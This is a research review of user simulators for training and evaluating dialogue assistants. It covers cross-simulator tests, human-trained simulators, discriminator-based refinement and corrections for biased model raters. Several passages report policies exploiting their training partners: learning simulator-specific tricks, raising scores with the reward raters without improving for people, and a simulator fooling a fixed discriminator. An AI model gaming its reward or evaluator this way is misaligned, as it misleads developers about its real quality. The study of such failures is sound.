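Deng and colleagues measured PPDPP's gains with the same kind of simulated patient used to train it. Researchers had reason to distrust such results as early as 2005. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, published that year, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues trained flight-booking policies with three different simulated users, then tested every policy with all three.

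These simulated users were statistical models, estimated from 697 recorded conversations between people and four booking systems. The Bigram user's reply depended only on the system's last move. The Levin user followed more conversational conventions, and the Pietquin user also had a simple goal, a memory and a level of satisfaction. A policy had to obtain and confirm four facts (the two cities, the date and the time). It scored 25 points for each fact it obtained and another 25 for each it confirmed, and lost one point per action.

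The policy trained with the Bigram user scored 129.9 with that user but 62.9 with the Pietquin user. The best hand-written system in the recordings scored 108.2. In many situations, the policy had learned to repeat a detail back without asking anything. The Bigram user tended to answer anyway, but the Pietquin user often said nothing, especially if the detail was right, so the policy wasted turns waiting. Policies trained with the Levin and Pietquin users did well with those users and matched the Bigram-trained policy when tested with the Bigram user.

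Cross-simulator evaluation tests a policy with simulated users other than the one it was trained with. A large drop in score, such as from 129.9 to 62.9, shows that the policy learned something specific to its training simulator. A steady score is weaker evidence that the policy would work with real people. All three policies opened by asking for all four facts at once, which real callers would probably have found hard to answer. All three simulated users handled the question easily, so swapping them could not expose the fault.

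Schatzmann and colleagues had no people to test the policies on, so they checked whether real conversations went better when the booking system happened to act as a trained policy would have. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the Bigram policy. The correlations are in the expected order but weak, and few of the recorded conversations resemble what the policies would have done.

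### One assistant, four training partners

In May 2026, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran the missing test with people. Their policy is a general assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, which learns what to write and has no list of strategies to choose from. They trained copies of it with different simulated users, all built on the larger Qwen2.5-14B:

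- a basic role-player, instructed to act as a user from the first message on;
- a role-player that starts from a real person's opening message;
- a role-player that also starts from a real opening and receives a persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist;
- a human-trained simulator, which starts from a real opening and is fine-tuned on what users wrote in 268,636 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models.

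The simulated user had a rough goal for the conversation, which the assistant had to find out. After at most five exchanges, two language models rated the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward. Each assistant was trained on about 100,000 simulated conversations. The starting assistant, the raters, their instructions and the training algorithm were the same for every assistant.

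The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement on a topic they chose from a list. At each turn, participants saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply for at least five turns. Counting ties as half a win, the assistant trained with the basic role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one (95% interval 46.5–54.9%). The assistant trained with the human-trained simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained one (54.3–61.8%) and 57.3% with the assistant trained with the role-player.

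So training in simulation can produce an assistant that people like better, at least with the right simulated user. The improvement is modest, since participants still favoured the untrained assistant about 42% of the time. Training with the role-player may also have helped, because the interval around the 50.6% result includes a gain of nearly five points.

### Where the improvement came from

The two simulators in the human study differ both in fine-tuning and in how their training conversations began. The human-trained simulator opened each conversation with a real person's message, whereas the basic role-player made up its own. WildBench helps to separate the effects of these two differences. It consists of 1,024 conversations held out from WildChat, in which the assistant writes only the next reply. Three language models that played no part in training checked each reply against a list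 of about 11 requirements.

| Training partner | Requirements met | Wins against untrained, WildBench | Wins against untrained, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player, real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% | – |
| Role-player, real opening and persona | 57.7% | 61.3% | – |
| Human-trained simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Real opening messages account for 3 of the 7.9 points between the basic role-player and the human-trained simulator. The assistant trained with the human-trained simulator still won 60.0% of direct comparisons with the one trained on real openings alone, so fine-tuning also helped. How much real openings and fine-tuning each contributed to the gain among people is unknown, because participants never tried the assistants in the middle rows.

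Suh and colleagues list personas among the methods that improve a role-player, but their comparison gives little support for this. The assistant trained with personas won 51.0% of the time against the one trained with only real openings, with a margin of 2.8 points. Personas had not reduced strategy bias in the dialogue planners either.

Assistants trained with the stronger Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B as the role-player were no better, within the margin of error, than the one trained with the older Qwen2.5-14B. Enlarging the human-trained simulator from 7B to 14B also made no reliable difference, but the 32B version produced an assistant that met 64.8% of requirements and beat the 14B version's assistant in 56.8% of comparisons. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger model learns to imitate human messages more closely from the same data, while a stronger role-player only writes more fluently.

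They also trained an assistant without any simulated user. It read real conversations up to some point and wrote the next reply, which the same raters scored. On WildBench this assistant met 61.0% of requirements and won 49.3% of comparisons with the assistant trained with the human-trained simulator, in effect a draw. WildBench favors this assistant because the test has the same format as its training. In simulated conversations it scored 0.9 to 2.2 points lower out of 100, and people did not compare the two. The evidence is therefore stronger for training on real people's messages than for simulating whole conversations.

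### Limits of the human study

Testing on writing tasks probably exaggerates the human-trained simulator's advantage. On WildBench, the assistant trained with it had its largest lead over the one trained with the basic role-player in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and the two did not differ reliably in mathematics or coding. The assistants were also small by current standards (3 billion parameters, with a 1.5-billion version that people did not test), and everything was in English.

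The side-by-side design measures single replies more than conversations. Participants vote on a clarifying question before they can see whether it improves the result two turns later, and the competing reply may already offer a draft. Once participants switch between assistants, each assistant also continues from text that the other wrote. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, a 2026 paper on training assistants to ask questions, measures both the quality of the result and the burden on real users. Adding these measures here would be useful.

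Some participants said they chose a reply because it was longer or more comprehensive, while others complained that the assistant trained with the human-trained simulator wrote too much. The win rates are not adjusted for length. Language-model raters supplied the reward throughout, so the study compares simulated users only in combination with simulated ratings.

Each assistant also comes from a single training run, so the intervals reflect the choice of participants and test items but not random variation between training runs. Retraining the 1.5-billion-parameter assistant from scratch with the same four simulators gave the same ranking of simulators on WildBench, which is some reassurance.

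### What changing the test partner revealed

Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants with every simulator, plus a second human-trained one that they had fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations and had not used to train the assistants. The table gives ratings out of 100.

| Test partner | Untrained | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with personas | Trained with human-trained simulator |
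|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player, real opening and persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Human-trained simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second human-trained simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Training with the basic role-player raised the assistant's score with that role-player from 68.5 to 88.5, but people noticed no clear improvement. A developer who tested each assistant only with its own training partner would see 88.5 for this assistant and 82.5 for the one people preferred, and would choose the wrong one. Some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others, so scores are comparable only within the same row. The scores in the bottom two rows differ clearly and rank the assistants in the right order. When the test partner was the human-trained simulator, the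 assistant trained with it also increased its lead over the one trained on real openings as conversations went on, in line with the theorem on how mismatches accumulate.

But cross-simulator evaluation also overstated the benefit of training with the basic role-player. The assistant trained this way beat the untrained one by at least 11.9 points in every row of the table, including the two rows with human-trained simulators, yet people rated the assistants about equal.

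The most likely explanation is that only the simulated user changed between rows, while the raters were always the ones that had supplied the training reward. Anything the assistant had learned to do to get high ratings from them therefore raised its score with every simulated user. On WildBench, with different raters, the gain shrank to 2.5 percentage points. The tasks also differed from those in the human study, which may account for some of the gap. Agreement among simulated users about which assistant is better doesn't show that either assistant has improved for people.

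The same caution applies to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, which trained a small assistant separately with a prompted simulator, a fine-tuned simulator and a simulator of a new design. All three versions beat the untrained assistant on WildBench, as did the assistant trained with Suh and colleagues' basic role-player.

### Learning to write the user's side

The basic recipe for a human-trained simulator comes from Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, which introduced UserLM-8B. An assistant model learns to predict the assistant's side of a conversation. Naous and colleagues used 343,951 WildChat conversations to train a model on the other side. GPT-4o first wrote a short summary of what each user wanted, leaving out the details so that the simulator could not just copy them. Training then minimised

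loss = −Σₜ log P(uₜ | summary, conversation before turn *t*)

where uₜ is what the real user wrote at turn *t*. A conversation with three user messages yields four training examples. In the fourth, the correct output is a marker that ends the conversation, which is how the simulator learns when people leave.

| | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
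| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Ending the conversation where the real user did (F1) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Keeping to the request when offered something else | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

Naous and colleagues predicted real users' messages better when they started from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. This fits the theory that assistant training makes models poor at playing users. Instructions don't easily undo this effect. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model told to play a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and the researchers had to change the model's weights to close a gap that remained after prompting.

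When UserLM-8B replaced GPT-4o as the user in 65 mathematics and programming tasks, the assistant's score fell from 74.6 to 57.4. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but no people attempted the tasks, so it could equally be too low. UserLM-8B passed on only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added demands, such as a ban on Python's built-in minimum and maximum functions. A customer-service agent also did worse with simulators of this kind than with real people.

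Sounding like a real user also doesn't guarantee that a simulator will train a good assistant. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of simulators' realism with the WildBench results of the assistants trained on them. Message length, similarity in meaning to the real user's next message, and ending the conversation at the right time ranked the simulators in roughly the same order as their assistants' results, but average word length and capitalisation did not. The comparison included so few simulators that it is only weak evidence of what a developer should measure.

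### Training a simulator to pass as human

Fine-tuning trains a simulator to predict one message at a time, and its conversations can still look artificial as a whole. A further training stage uses a discriminator, a second model trained to distinguish real users from simulated ones. The simulator is then trained to produce output that the discriminator classifies as coming from a real user.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, did this for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on up to 160,000 real sessions. Their discriminator reads a session and gives, after each user message, a probability *p* that the user is real. Each message earns the change it causes in the log-odds:

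rₜ = log(pₜ ÷ (1 − pₜ)) − log(pₜ₋₁ ÷ (1 − pₜ₋₁))

A message that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 scores log 4, or about 1.4, and one that lowers it from 0.8 to 0.5 scores about -1.4. The simulator writes eight alternatives to the most and least convincing messages in a session. The program pairs convincing alternatives with unconvincing ones and trains the simulator to prefer the convincing ones. It then trains a new discriminator on the improved simulator and repeats the process.

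After three rounds, the vocabulary of simulated users was closer to that of real ones. Discriminator accuracy fell to "near-random levels", as the abstract reports, but only at the start of a session. For two refined versions of the simulator, accuracy in detecting simulated patients was 53–54% after one message and 87–90% by the 25th turn.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether simulated patients exposed the same faults in the chatbot as real ones. GPT-5 searched the sessions for more than 35 kinds of problem, such as dismissive replies and circular conversations. It found problems in 3.02% of the chatbot's messages to real users, 3.07–3.31% of its messages to fine-tuned simulators, and only 0.98–2.54% of its messages to role-playing simulators, which were too compliant. Across 14 versions of the chatbot, simulated and real problem rates correlated at 0.53 with the fine-tuned simulator,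 0.82 after two rounds of DIAL and 0.78 after three. Llama-3.3 with a prompt and no fine-tuning reached 0.63, so fine-tuning alone matched the overall problem rate but did not rank the versions any better. These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 14 versions. The 95% interval around 0.82 runs from about 0.51 to 0.94 (calculated).

In one test, they fine-tuned three chatbots on problem cases they had generated with the simulator, hoping to reduce the problems. They then measured how often the problems occurred with simulated and real users.

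| Chatbot | Simulated users, before and after | Real users, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.65% → 3.25% | 2.71% → 3.56% |
| B | 2.42% → 2.87% | 2.32% → 2.64% |
| C | 1.78% → 2.13% | 1.54% → 1.42% |

The training backfired, increasing problems with simulated users for all three chatbots and with real users for chatbot A, the only one whose change with real users was statistically reliable. Zhu and colleagues say the problem rate moved in the same direction with simulated and real users every time, but chatbot C's rate fell slightly with real users. Still, the simulation would have given a developer reason not to release chatbot A. This test used the fine-tuned simulator without DIAL, and the researchers leave training a policy with the DIAL-refined simulator to future work.

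A simulator can exploit a discriminator just as a dialogue policy can exploit a critic. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, saw this within 75 training steps when they kept the discriminator fixed. Their simulator learned to write much longer messages over fewer turns, which fooled that discriminator and resembled no real user. They therefore retrain the discriminator every 25 steps. To stop the simulator from forgetting its task, they use the reward

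quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator repeats itself, copies its instructions or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's requirements that the simulator passes on. Naturalness is 1 if the simulator fools the discriminator. Termination rewards the simulator for ending the conversation only after it has passed on all the requirements.

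UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time. A valid conversation covers at least 80% of the requirements, ends properly, passes the quality check and gets past at least one of three detectors. The simulator that Suh and colleagues had used to train their best assistant did so 14.1% of the time. Although most of that simulator's conversations failed this fairly lenient test, it trained an assistant that people preferred. Finding out whether UserLM-2.0 would train a better one requires a separate experiment.

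Gul and colleagues found that using a language model to judge naturalness did not reliably make the simulator more realistic. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge and reports better results than its baselines, including in human evaluation. Its judge also considers the particular user's history, which may make an imitation easier to spot. *MIMESIS* (2026) contributes 2,155 conversations in which users recorded why they wrote each message and how they understood the assistant's replies.

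### Whose behaviour the simulator copies

A human-trained simulator imitates people as they behaved when its data were collected. Suh and colleagues' simulator learned from people talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Users may have become more demanding since, or learned to write differently. The second human-trained simulator provides a partial test of this, because its data are from a later period and mostly from conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. The best assistant still led with that simulator, scoring 82.8 against 76.8 for the next best assistant trained with simulators. But the users had come to the same website, and all the conversations were in English.

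Cleaning the data also changes the user population. Suh and colleagues worked from a version of WildChat without toxic conversations, and dropped conversations that opened with frequently repeated phrases. In the later collection, dropping repeated openings removed about three-quarters of the English conversations. Gul and colleagues left out every conversation with only one user message. These are sensible ways to get varied, usable training data. But the simulators were trained on few abusive users, and UserLM-2.0 on no users who left after a single reply, though both groups are important customers for a policy that sells something.

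Naous and colleagues describe UserLM as a simulation of a broad, general audience and expect that particular groups will need their own simulators. For example, if speakers of African American Vernacular English are a small part of the data, a simulator can match the average user well and still fail to reveal the failures of the customer-service agent that did worst with them.

WildChat's users were also asking a chatbot for help, not haggling over a mattress or deciding whether to donate, so a simulator trained on their messages would not specifically learn how people do those things. Developers of negotiation or counselling systems would need recordings from their own setting, as Zhu and colleagues had. Even with those recordings, a more accurate simulator would not correct a badly chosen goal for the dialogue system.

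### When the policy leads the conversation somewhere new

A simulator trained on human data can also become unrealistic when training the policy leads to conversations unlike any in that data, as Suh and colleagues acknowledge. Their best assistant still improved for real people after about 300 training steps, so the simulator remained useful up to that point, but longer training or a policy with a more unusual strategy could move conversations further from the data.

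Simulated conversations can start from the middle of real ones and continue for only a turn or two, which leaves less time for errors to grow. But a policy trained this way would rarely be rewarded for an early question that helps only much later. The alternative is to let people talk to the partly trained assistant from time to time and retrain the simulator on what they write. That would show how real users respond to the policy's new behavior, but it requires some of the human conversations that simulation was supposed to replace.

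## Detecting errors that simulators share

Collecting human conversations is expensive, so developers want to know from simulations alone when human data is needed. One inexpensive check is whether several simulators agree. Cross-simulator evaluation applies this check to dialogue policies, but a policy can score well with every simulator if the simulators share the same errors.

### What disagreement measures

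Suppose that real people donate in 40% of conversations with a fundraising system, and that three simulated users donate in 58%, 60% and 65%. Each estimate has three parts:

estimate = human value + shared error + individual deviation

| Simulator | Estimate | Human value | Shared error | Individual deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 40 | +21 | −3 |
| B | 60 | 40 | +21 | −1 |
| C | 65 | 40 | +21 | +4 |

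The shared error is the average of the three simulators' errors, so the individual deviations add up to zero. One measure of disagreement is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the estimates from their own mean of 61%, which is (3 + 1 + 4) ÷ 3 = 2.7 points. It depends only on the last column, because a shared error moves every estimate and the mean by the same amount. If the human value were 61%, the shared error would be zero, but the estimates would still be 58, 60 and 65 and the disagreement 2.7 points, so the estimates alone can't be used to tell whether the simulators share an error.

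Wide disagreement is still a useful warning, since the simulators can't all be right. If their errors were independent, close agreement would be reassuring, and the average in this example would have a standard error of only about 2 points. But the developer is trying to find out whether the simulators share an error, so can't assume that their errors are independent.

Even without human data, order-swap and padding tests can expose a bias that every rater has, because the tester knows how an unbiased rater would answer. But these tests cover only the biases that someone has thought of, and they can't show what real people would do, such as how many would donate.

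### Six simulators and 60 survey questions

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured how well disagreement predicts error, using survey answers rather than dialogues. Six language models from four families answered 60 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys with human results for 12 countries. They answered each question many times, each time as a randomly chosen person from a given country. Zerhoudi then examined estimates of the proportion of a country's people who choose an option, and of the difference in that proportion between two countries.

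To decide whether an estimate was good enough, Zerhoudi set an equivalence margin, the largest error that would be acceptable, at 10 percentage points. The survey and the simulation are both samples, so the measured error is itself uncertain. The test therefore compares the whole 95% interval around the error with the margin. These examples show the three possible verdicts:

| Measured error | Standard error | 95% interval | Verdict |
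|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 1 point | 5 to 9 | Supported |
| 15 points | 2 points | 11 to 19 | Contradicted |
| 7 points | 12 points | −17 to 31 | Unresolved |

In the last row, the true error could be zero or 30 points, so the result is unresolved and doesn't count as a pass. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference there, but a researcher could get the same result for almost any simulator by surveying few enough people. Zerhoudi fixed the margin in advance because a margin that grew with the uncertainty would make a small human sample easier to match.

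Of the 14,388 differences between countries, the test supported 20%, contradicted 32% and left 48% unresolved. Between about a third and four-fifths of the estimates could be invalid, depending on the unresolved cases. Zerhoudi's own invalidity rates exclude the unresolved cases.

### How well disagreement predicts invalid estimates

Zerhoudi reports the predictive power of disagreement as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the simulators disagree more about a randomly chosen invalid estimate than about a randomly chosen valid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. If two invalid estimates have disagreements of 12 and 5 points and two valid ones have 8 and 3, the invalid estimate has the larger disagreement in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

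The AUC was 0.87 for differences between countries and 0.71 for single proportions. The AUC for differences was about the same when Zerhoudi used only one model from each family.

When Zerhoudi kept only the option that the simulators chose most often for each question, the AUC fell sharply, to 0.61 for differences and 0.35 for proportions. An AUC below 0.5 means that greater disagreement tends to go with better estimates. The AUC may have been higher with all the options included because some are rarely chosen. Both the error and the disagreement are usually small for those options, which raises the AUC without helping on the answers that matter. Developers of dialogue systems often care about a single outcome, such as whether users donate, so 0.61 may be closer to what they would get.

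Zerhoudi also calculated the effect of sending the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement to people and keeping the simulated results for the rest. Among resolved comparisons with simulated results, the invalid share (those wrong by over 10 points) fell from 63.7% to 54.8%. Of all the comparisons left to the simulators, 51% were unresolved.

The cause was that well over a fifth of the estimates were bad, and the simulators agreed on many of the bad ones. Poor selection was not to blame, since the published shares imply that the test had supported only about 2% of the comparisons sent to people.

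### The part that cancels

Zerhoudi split the variance of the six simulators' errors on single proportions into parts. The simulators shared 58% of this variance, and 65% of the shared portion was the same in every country.

An error that is the same in every country cancels when countries are compared. Suppose 50% of Germans and 30% of Poles choose an option, and the simulators overestimate both figures by 15 points, giving 65% and 45%. The difference is still 20 points. Once this error cancels, more of the remaining error is specific to individual simulators and can be detected from their disagreement. Zerhoudi offers this as an explanation for the higher AUC.

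Cancellation had a smaller effect on accuracy. The average error was 19.9 points for single proportions and 16.6 for differences. Shared errors that vary between countries don't cancel, and these made up 21% of the original variance. In a secondary analysis of questions with ordered answers, 58% of the error variance in differences was still shared.

A correction test supports the explanation. For each answer option, Zerhoudi calculated the simulators' average error in seven countries and subtracted it from the simulators' estimates for the other five. This lowered the average error in those five from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Corrections calculated from unrelated questions raised it to 24.6 points, so the improvement didn't come from just shifting the numbers. The correction helped most on questions where the error varied least across the first seven countries.

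The disagreement scores stayed exactly the same because each correction shifted all six simulators equally. The AUC barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.71. The simulations had become considerably more accurate, but a developer who monitored only their disagreement would not have noticed. Finding the offsets required human answers from seven countries.

### From countries to dialogue systems

For dialogue, the two countries become two systems, A and B. If *v* is a system's value to people and *e* is the rater's error, then

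measured difference = (v_A + e_A) − (v_B + e_B) = true difference + (e_A − e_B)

A rater biases a comparison when it overrates one system more than another. If it gives a system that reassures people 1.2 points too many and one that asks questions 0.5 too many, the reassuring system gets an undeserved lead of 0.7. If it gave both 1.2 points too many, the difference between them would still be correct. A second rater with the same preference will repeat the error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* describes a similar error, in which a rater marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer, and so overrates models that make the same mistakes.

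Cancellation also doesn't help when the absolute score matters, as it does for PPDPP's success threshold. An error can't stay constant near the top of a scale either, because a rater that adds a point to a system that deserves 3 out of 5 can add at most half a point to one that deserves 4.5.

Zerhoudi briefly tried simulators on recorded persuasion dialogues in which people had decided whether to donate. Comparisons were more accurate than single estimates, but all the simulators overstated engagement so uniformly that Zerhoudi could not evaluate disagreement among them as a predictor.

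### Tests on counselling ratings

Ratings of mental-health replies directly test whether errors cancel. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared how four language-model raters and three experts with psychiatric training scored replies to 1,000 messages on a five-point scale. The researchers calculated two versions of the intraclass correlation from each system's average scores. The consistency version ignores a constant difference between raters, and the absolute-agreement version counts it.

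The models scored empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points too high. Absolute agreement with the experts was poor (0.29 to 0.50), but consistency was good (0.84 to 0.91), so most of the inflation would cancel when systems are compared. With only nine systems per rater, these values are imprecise, and GPT-4o's consistency could plausibly be from 0.33 to 0.89.

The safety ratings show that an error does not always cancel out, even when it is small on average. The inflation was only 0.12 to 0.25 points, yet consistency ranged from 0.26 to 0.69. The experts gave every system at least 4.46 for safety, so there was little difference between systems to measure.

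*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025; updated August 2026) tested whole conversations instead of single-turn replies like these. Fifteen counselling experts and four recent models rated 18 Japanese-language sessions between a model counsellor and a simulated client. In 12 of the sessions, the counsellor was GPT-4 Turbo, given either a minimal instruction or a structured prompt that required two reflections before each question.

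The experts rated the structured counsellor 0.83 points higher than the minimal one for overall quality. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5 each rated it 0.47 points lower, Claude Opus 4.8 rated it 0.06 lower, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.20 higher. All four models overrated both counsellors, but they overrated the minimal one more, so the error did not cancel in the comparison, and three of the four models rated the minimal counsellor higher.

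The table applies the earlier decomposition to the structured counsellor's lead on each quality that the raters scored.

| Quality | Lead according to experts | Average lead according to the models | Shared error | Disagreement among the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | +0.83 | −0.20 | −1.03 | 0.27 |
| Empathy | +0.93 | +0.93 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Partnership | +1.11 | +1.85 | +0.74 | 0.56 |
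| Drawing out reasons to change | +0.88 | +1.26 | +0.38 | 0.48 |
| Responding to reasons not to change | +0.33 | +0.01 | −0.32 | 0.24 |

*Calculated from the published average scores*

The models disagreed about as much on overall quality as on empathy, but their average matched the experts only on empathy. On overall quality, it favoured the counsellor the experts had not preferred. The models disagreed most about partnership, even though they all preferred the same counsellor as the experts. Five qualities from 12 sessions are too few to establish how often disagreement between models is a misleading sign of error, and individual experts agreed only weakly with one another. But the experts' preference for the structured counsellor on overall quality was statistically reliable, so noise in their ratings probably doesn't explain why the models' average favoured the other one.

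The models' written reasons suggest an error that favours a particular style. These reasons often included praise for a respectful tone, orderly structure and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts criticised shallow reflection and too much direction.

Zerhoudi's kind of correction would also have failed here for overall quality. GPT-5.5 overrated the minimal counsellor by 2.22 points. Subtracting that from its score for the structured counsellor gives 1.92, which is 1.30 below the experts' score, while the uncorrected score was only 0.92 too high. For empathy, the same correction would have reduced GPT-5.5's error from 0.88 to 0.40. An offset from one system is useful for another only if the error is similar for both, and finding that out requires human ratings of both.

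### When raters agree about a comparison

Comparisons can work well when systems differ clearly. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench (2026)*, which tests coding assistants in conversation, a model rater agreed only moderately with people about the coherence of single dialogues (weighted kappa of 0.51). But among pairs of systems whose human ratings differed reliably, it put 84.3% in the right order. Some of that improvement comes from random errors averaging out, which happens whether or not the rater has a constant bias.

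*EIBench (2026)* used two simulators from different model families to rank systems on emotional support. The simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other, but at only 0.82 and 0.70 with a human ranking. The two models that people ranked highest were in the middle of both simulators' rankings. The paper suggests that the simulators undervalue some ways of speaking, such as Gemini's habit of proposing to work things out together. If so, comparing systems does not remove this shared error, because it lowers the scores only of systems that speak in those ways.

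Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested the common practice of repeating a comparison with a rater from another company. They used 4,000 human votes on single replies in Chatbot Arena. People clearly preferred one system in 23 of the 33 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the human preference in 22 of those 23 and misjudged the same remaining pair, so adding the second rater did not reveal the first one's error.

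The check did help with a poor rater. GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off, was right in only 7 of its 14 clear conclusions. Requiring Haiku to agree left 8 conclusions, 7 of them right, but gave no answer for the other 15 pairs. A developer can't tell from the model ratings alone which of these situations they are in.

All five of Han and Kim's raters also scored systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than Arena voters did, so switching to another of the five would not have removed that difference. The difference may not be entirely the raters' error, because Arena votes measure what visitors like rather than which reply is correct.

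More raters provide less extra evidence than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent raters a panel is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In a panel of ten raters, made up of five small open models each run with two prompts, the average correlation was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent raters. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were over 90% accurate on the same kind of test, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Together they were equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent raters.

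The tests used pairs of replies with reference answers. ρ can't be calculated without such answers, because two raters that always agree may both be right every time or may make all the same mistakes.

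## Correcting biased ratings and rewards

Hossain and colleagues needed reference answers to calculate how far the errors of several raters overlap. A developer who collects human judgements for this purpose can also use them to correct the ratings. Correcting the average score of a finished system is fairly easy, but correcting a reward during training is harder because the policy changes in response to the reward.

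### Adding a small human sample to many model ratings

Suppose a model rates 10,000 dialogues between a support system and its users, and its average rating is 7.8 out of 10. People rate a random sample of 200 of these dialogues and give an average of 6.9. The model's average for the same 200 is 7.7, which is 0.8 too high. The corrected mean for all 10,000 is therefore 7.8 + (6.9 − 7.7) = 7.0.

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. If *f* is the model's rating of a dialogue and *y* the human rating, then

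corrected mean = (mean of *f* over all N dialogues) + (mean of *y* − *f* over the n dialogues in the human sample)

variance ≈ Var(f) ÷ N + Var(y − f) ÷ n

The human ratings alone would give a variance of Var(y) ÷ n. Since N is large, the first term is tiny, so the correction helps if the differences between human and model ratings vary less than the human ratings do. The model's average error doesn't matter, so a rater that always scored exactly three points too high would be as useful as a perfect one. An unbiased but erratic rater, however, can make the estimate worse than the human sample alone.

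To avoid that, a developer can give the model less weight. The corrected mean can also be written as 6.9 + (7.8 − 7.7), which is the human average plus an adjustment because the model rated the 200 dialogues slightly lower than the rest. Multiplying the adjustment by a weight λ still gives an unbiased estimate, and the best weight is

λ = Cov(y, f) ÷ [Var(f) × (1 + n ÷ N)]

The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 1.5 for both human and model ratings. The standard error of the human average alone is then 0.106.

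| Correlation between human and model ratings | Standard error with λ = 1 | Standard error with the best λ | Human ratings needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 227 |
| 0.80 | 0.069 | 0.065 | 537 |
| 0.95 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 1,736 |

*Calculated for 200 human ratings and 10,000 model ratings. The last column uses the best λ.*

Dou and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.35 between model and human ratings of single conversations. At that correlation, 10,000 model ratings add only as much precision as 27 extra human ratings. Without correction, the model's average rating would look very precise, with a standard error of 0.015, but it would be biased.

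The corrected mean estimates how people would have rated the responses, so it keeps any bias they have, including any preference for flattery. The timing of the human ratings also matters, since Liang and colleagues' shoppers rated the misleading chatbot well until they knew the outcome.

### When the users are simulated too

If the 10,000 dialogues are simulated and the 200 are real, subtracting 0.8 removes the rater's error on real conversations but not the difference between simulated and real conversations. To correct both, the developer can simulate a user for each of the 200 participants, with the same profile and task, and compare the model's rating of the simulated conversation with the participant's rating of the real one. These ratings will usually correlate less than when the model rates the real conversation.

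Such a correction applies only to one combination of simulated user and rater. In *Development of an Evaluation System for a Fan-Engagement Chat Application*, Fujita, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate five character chatbots on six qualities. When Gemini also played the fan, all 30 scores were 4 or 5 out of 5. When a very small model fine-tuned on real fans' messages played the fan, the memory scores of three chatbots fell from 5 to 2. The chatbot the researchers expected to be weakest got 5 for every quality. The small model often wrote nonsense, so the scores from its conversations may be the worse guide, but no people rated the conversations, and Fujita and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't verify either set of scores.

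### An application to ranking

The simple formula assumes that the human-rated dialogues are a random sample. Developers often prefer to collect human ratings where they expect to learn most, such as on dialogues that the raters disagree about. The average error on those dialogues may be unusually large, so subtracting it from every score would overcorrect.

In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) deal with this by weighting each human judgement by the inverse of the probability of collecting it. If a platform shows one pair of systems in 50% of rounds and another in 5%, a vote on the first pair has a weight of 2 and a vote on the second has a weight of 20. Their method, PP-Rank, combines these weighted votes with a model's predictions and chooses λ from the data.

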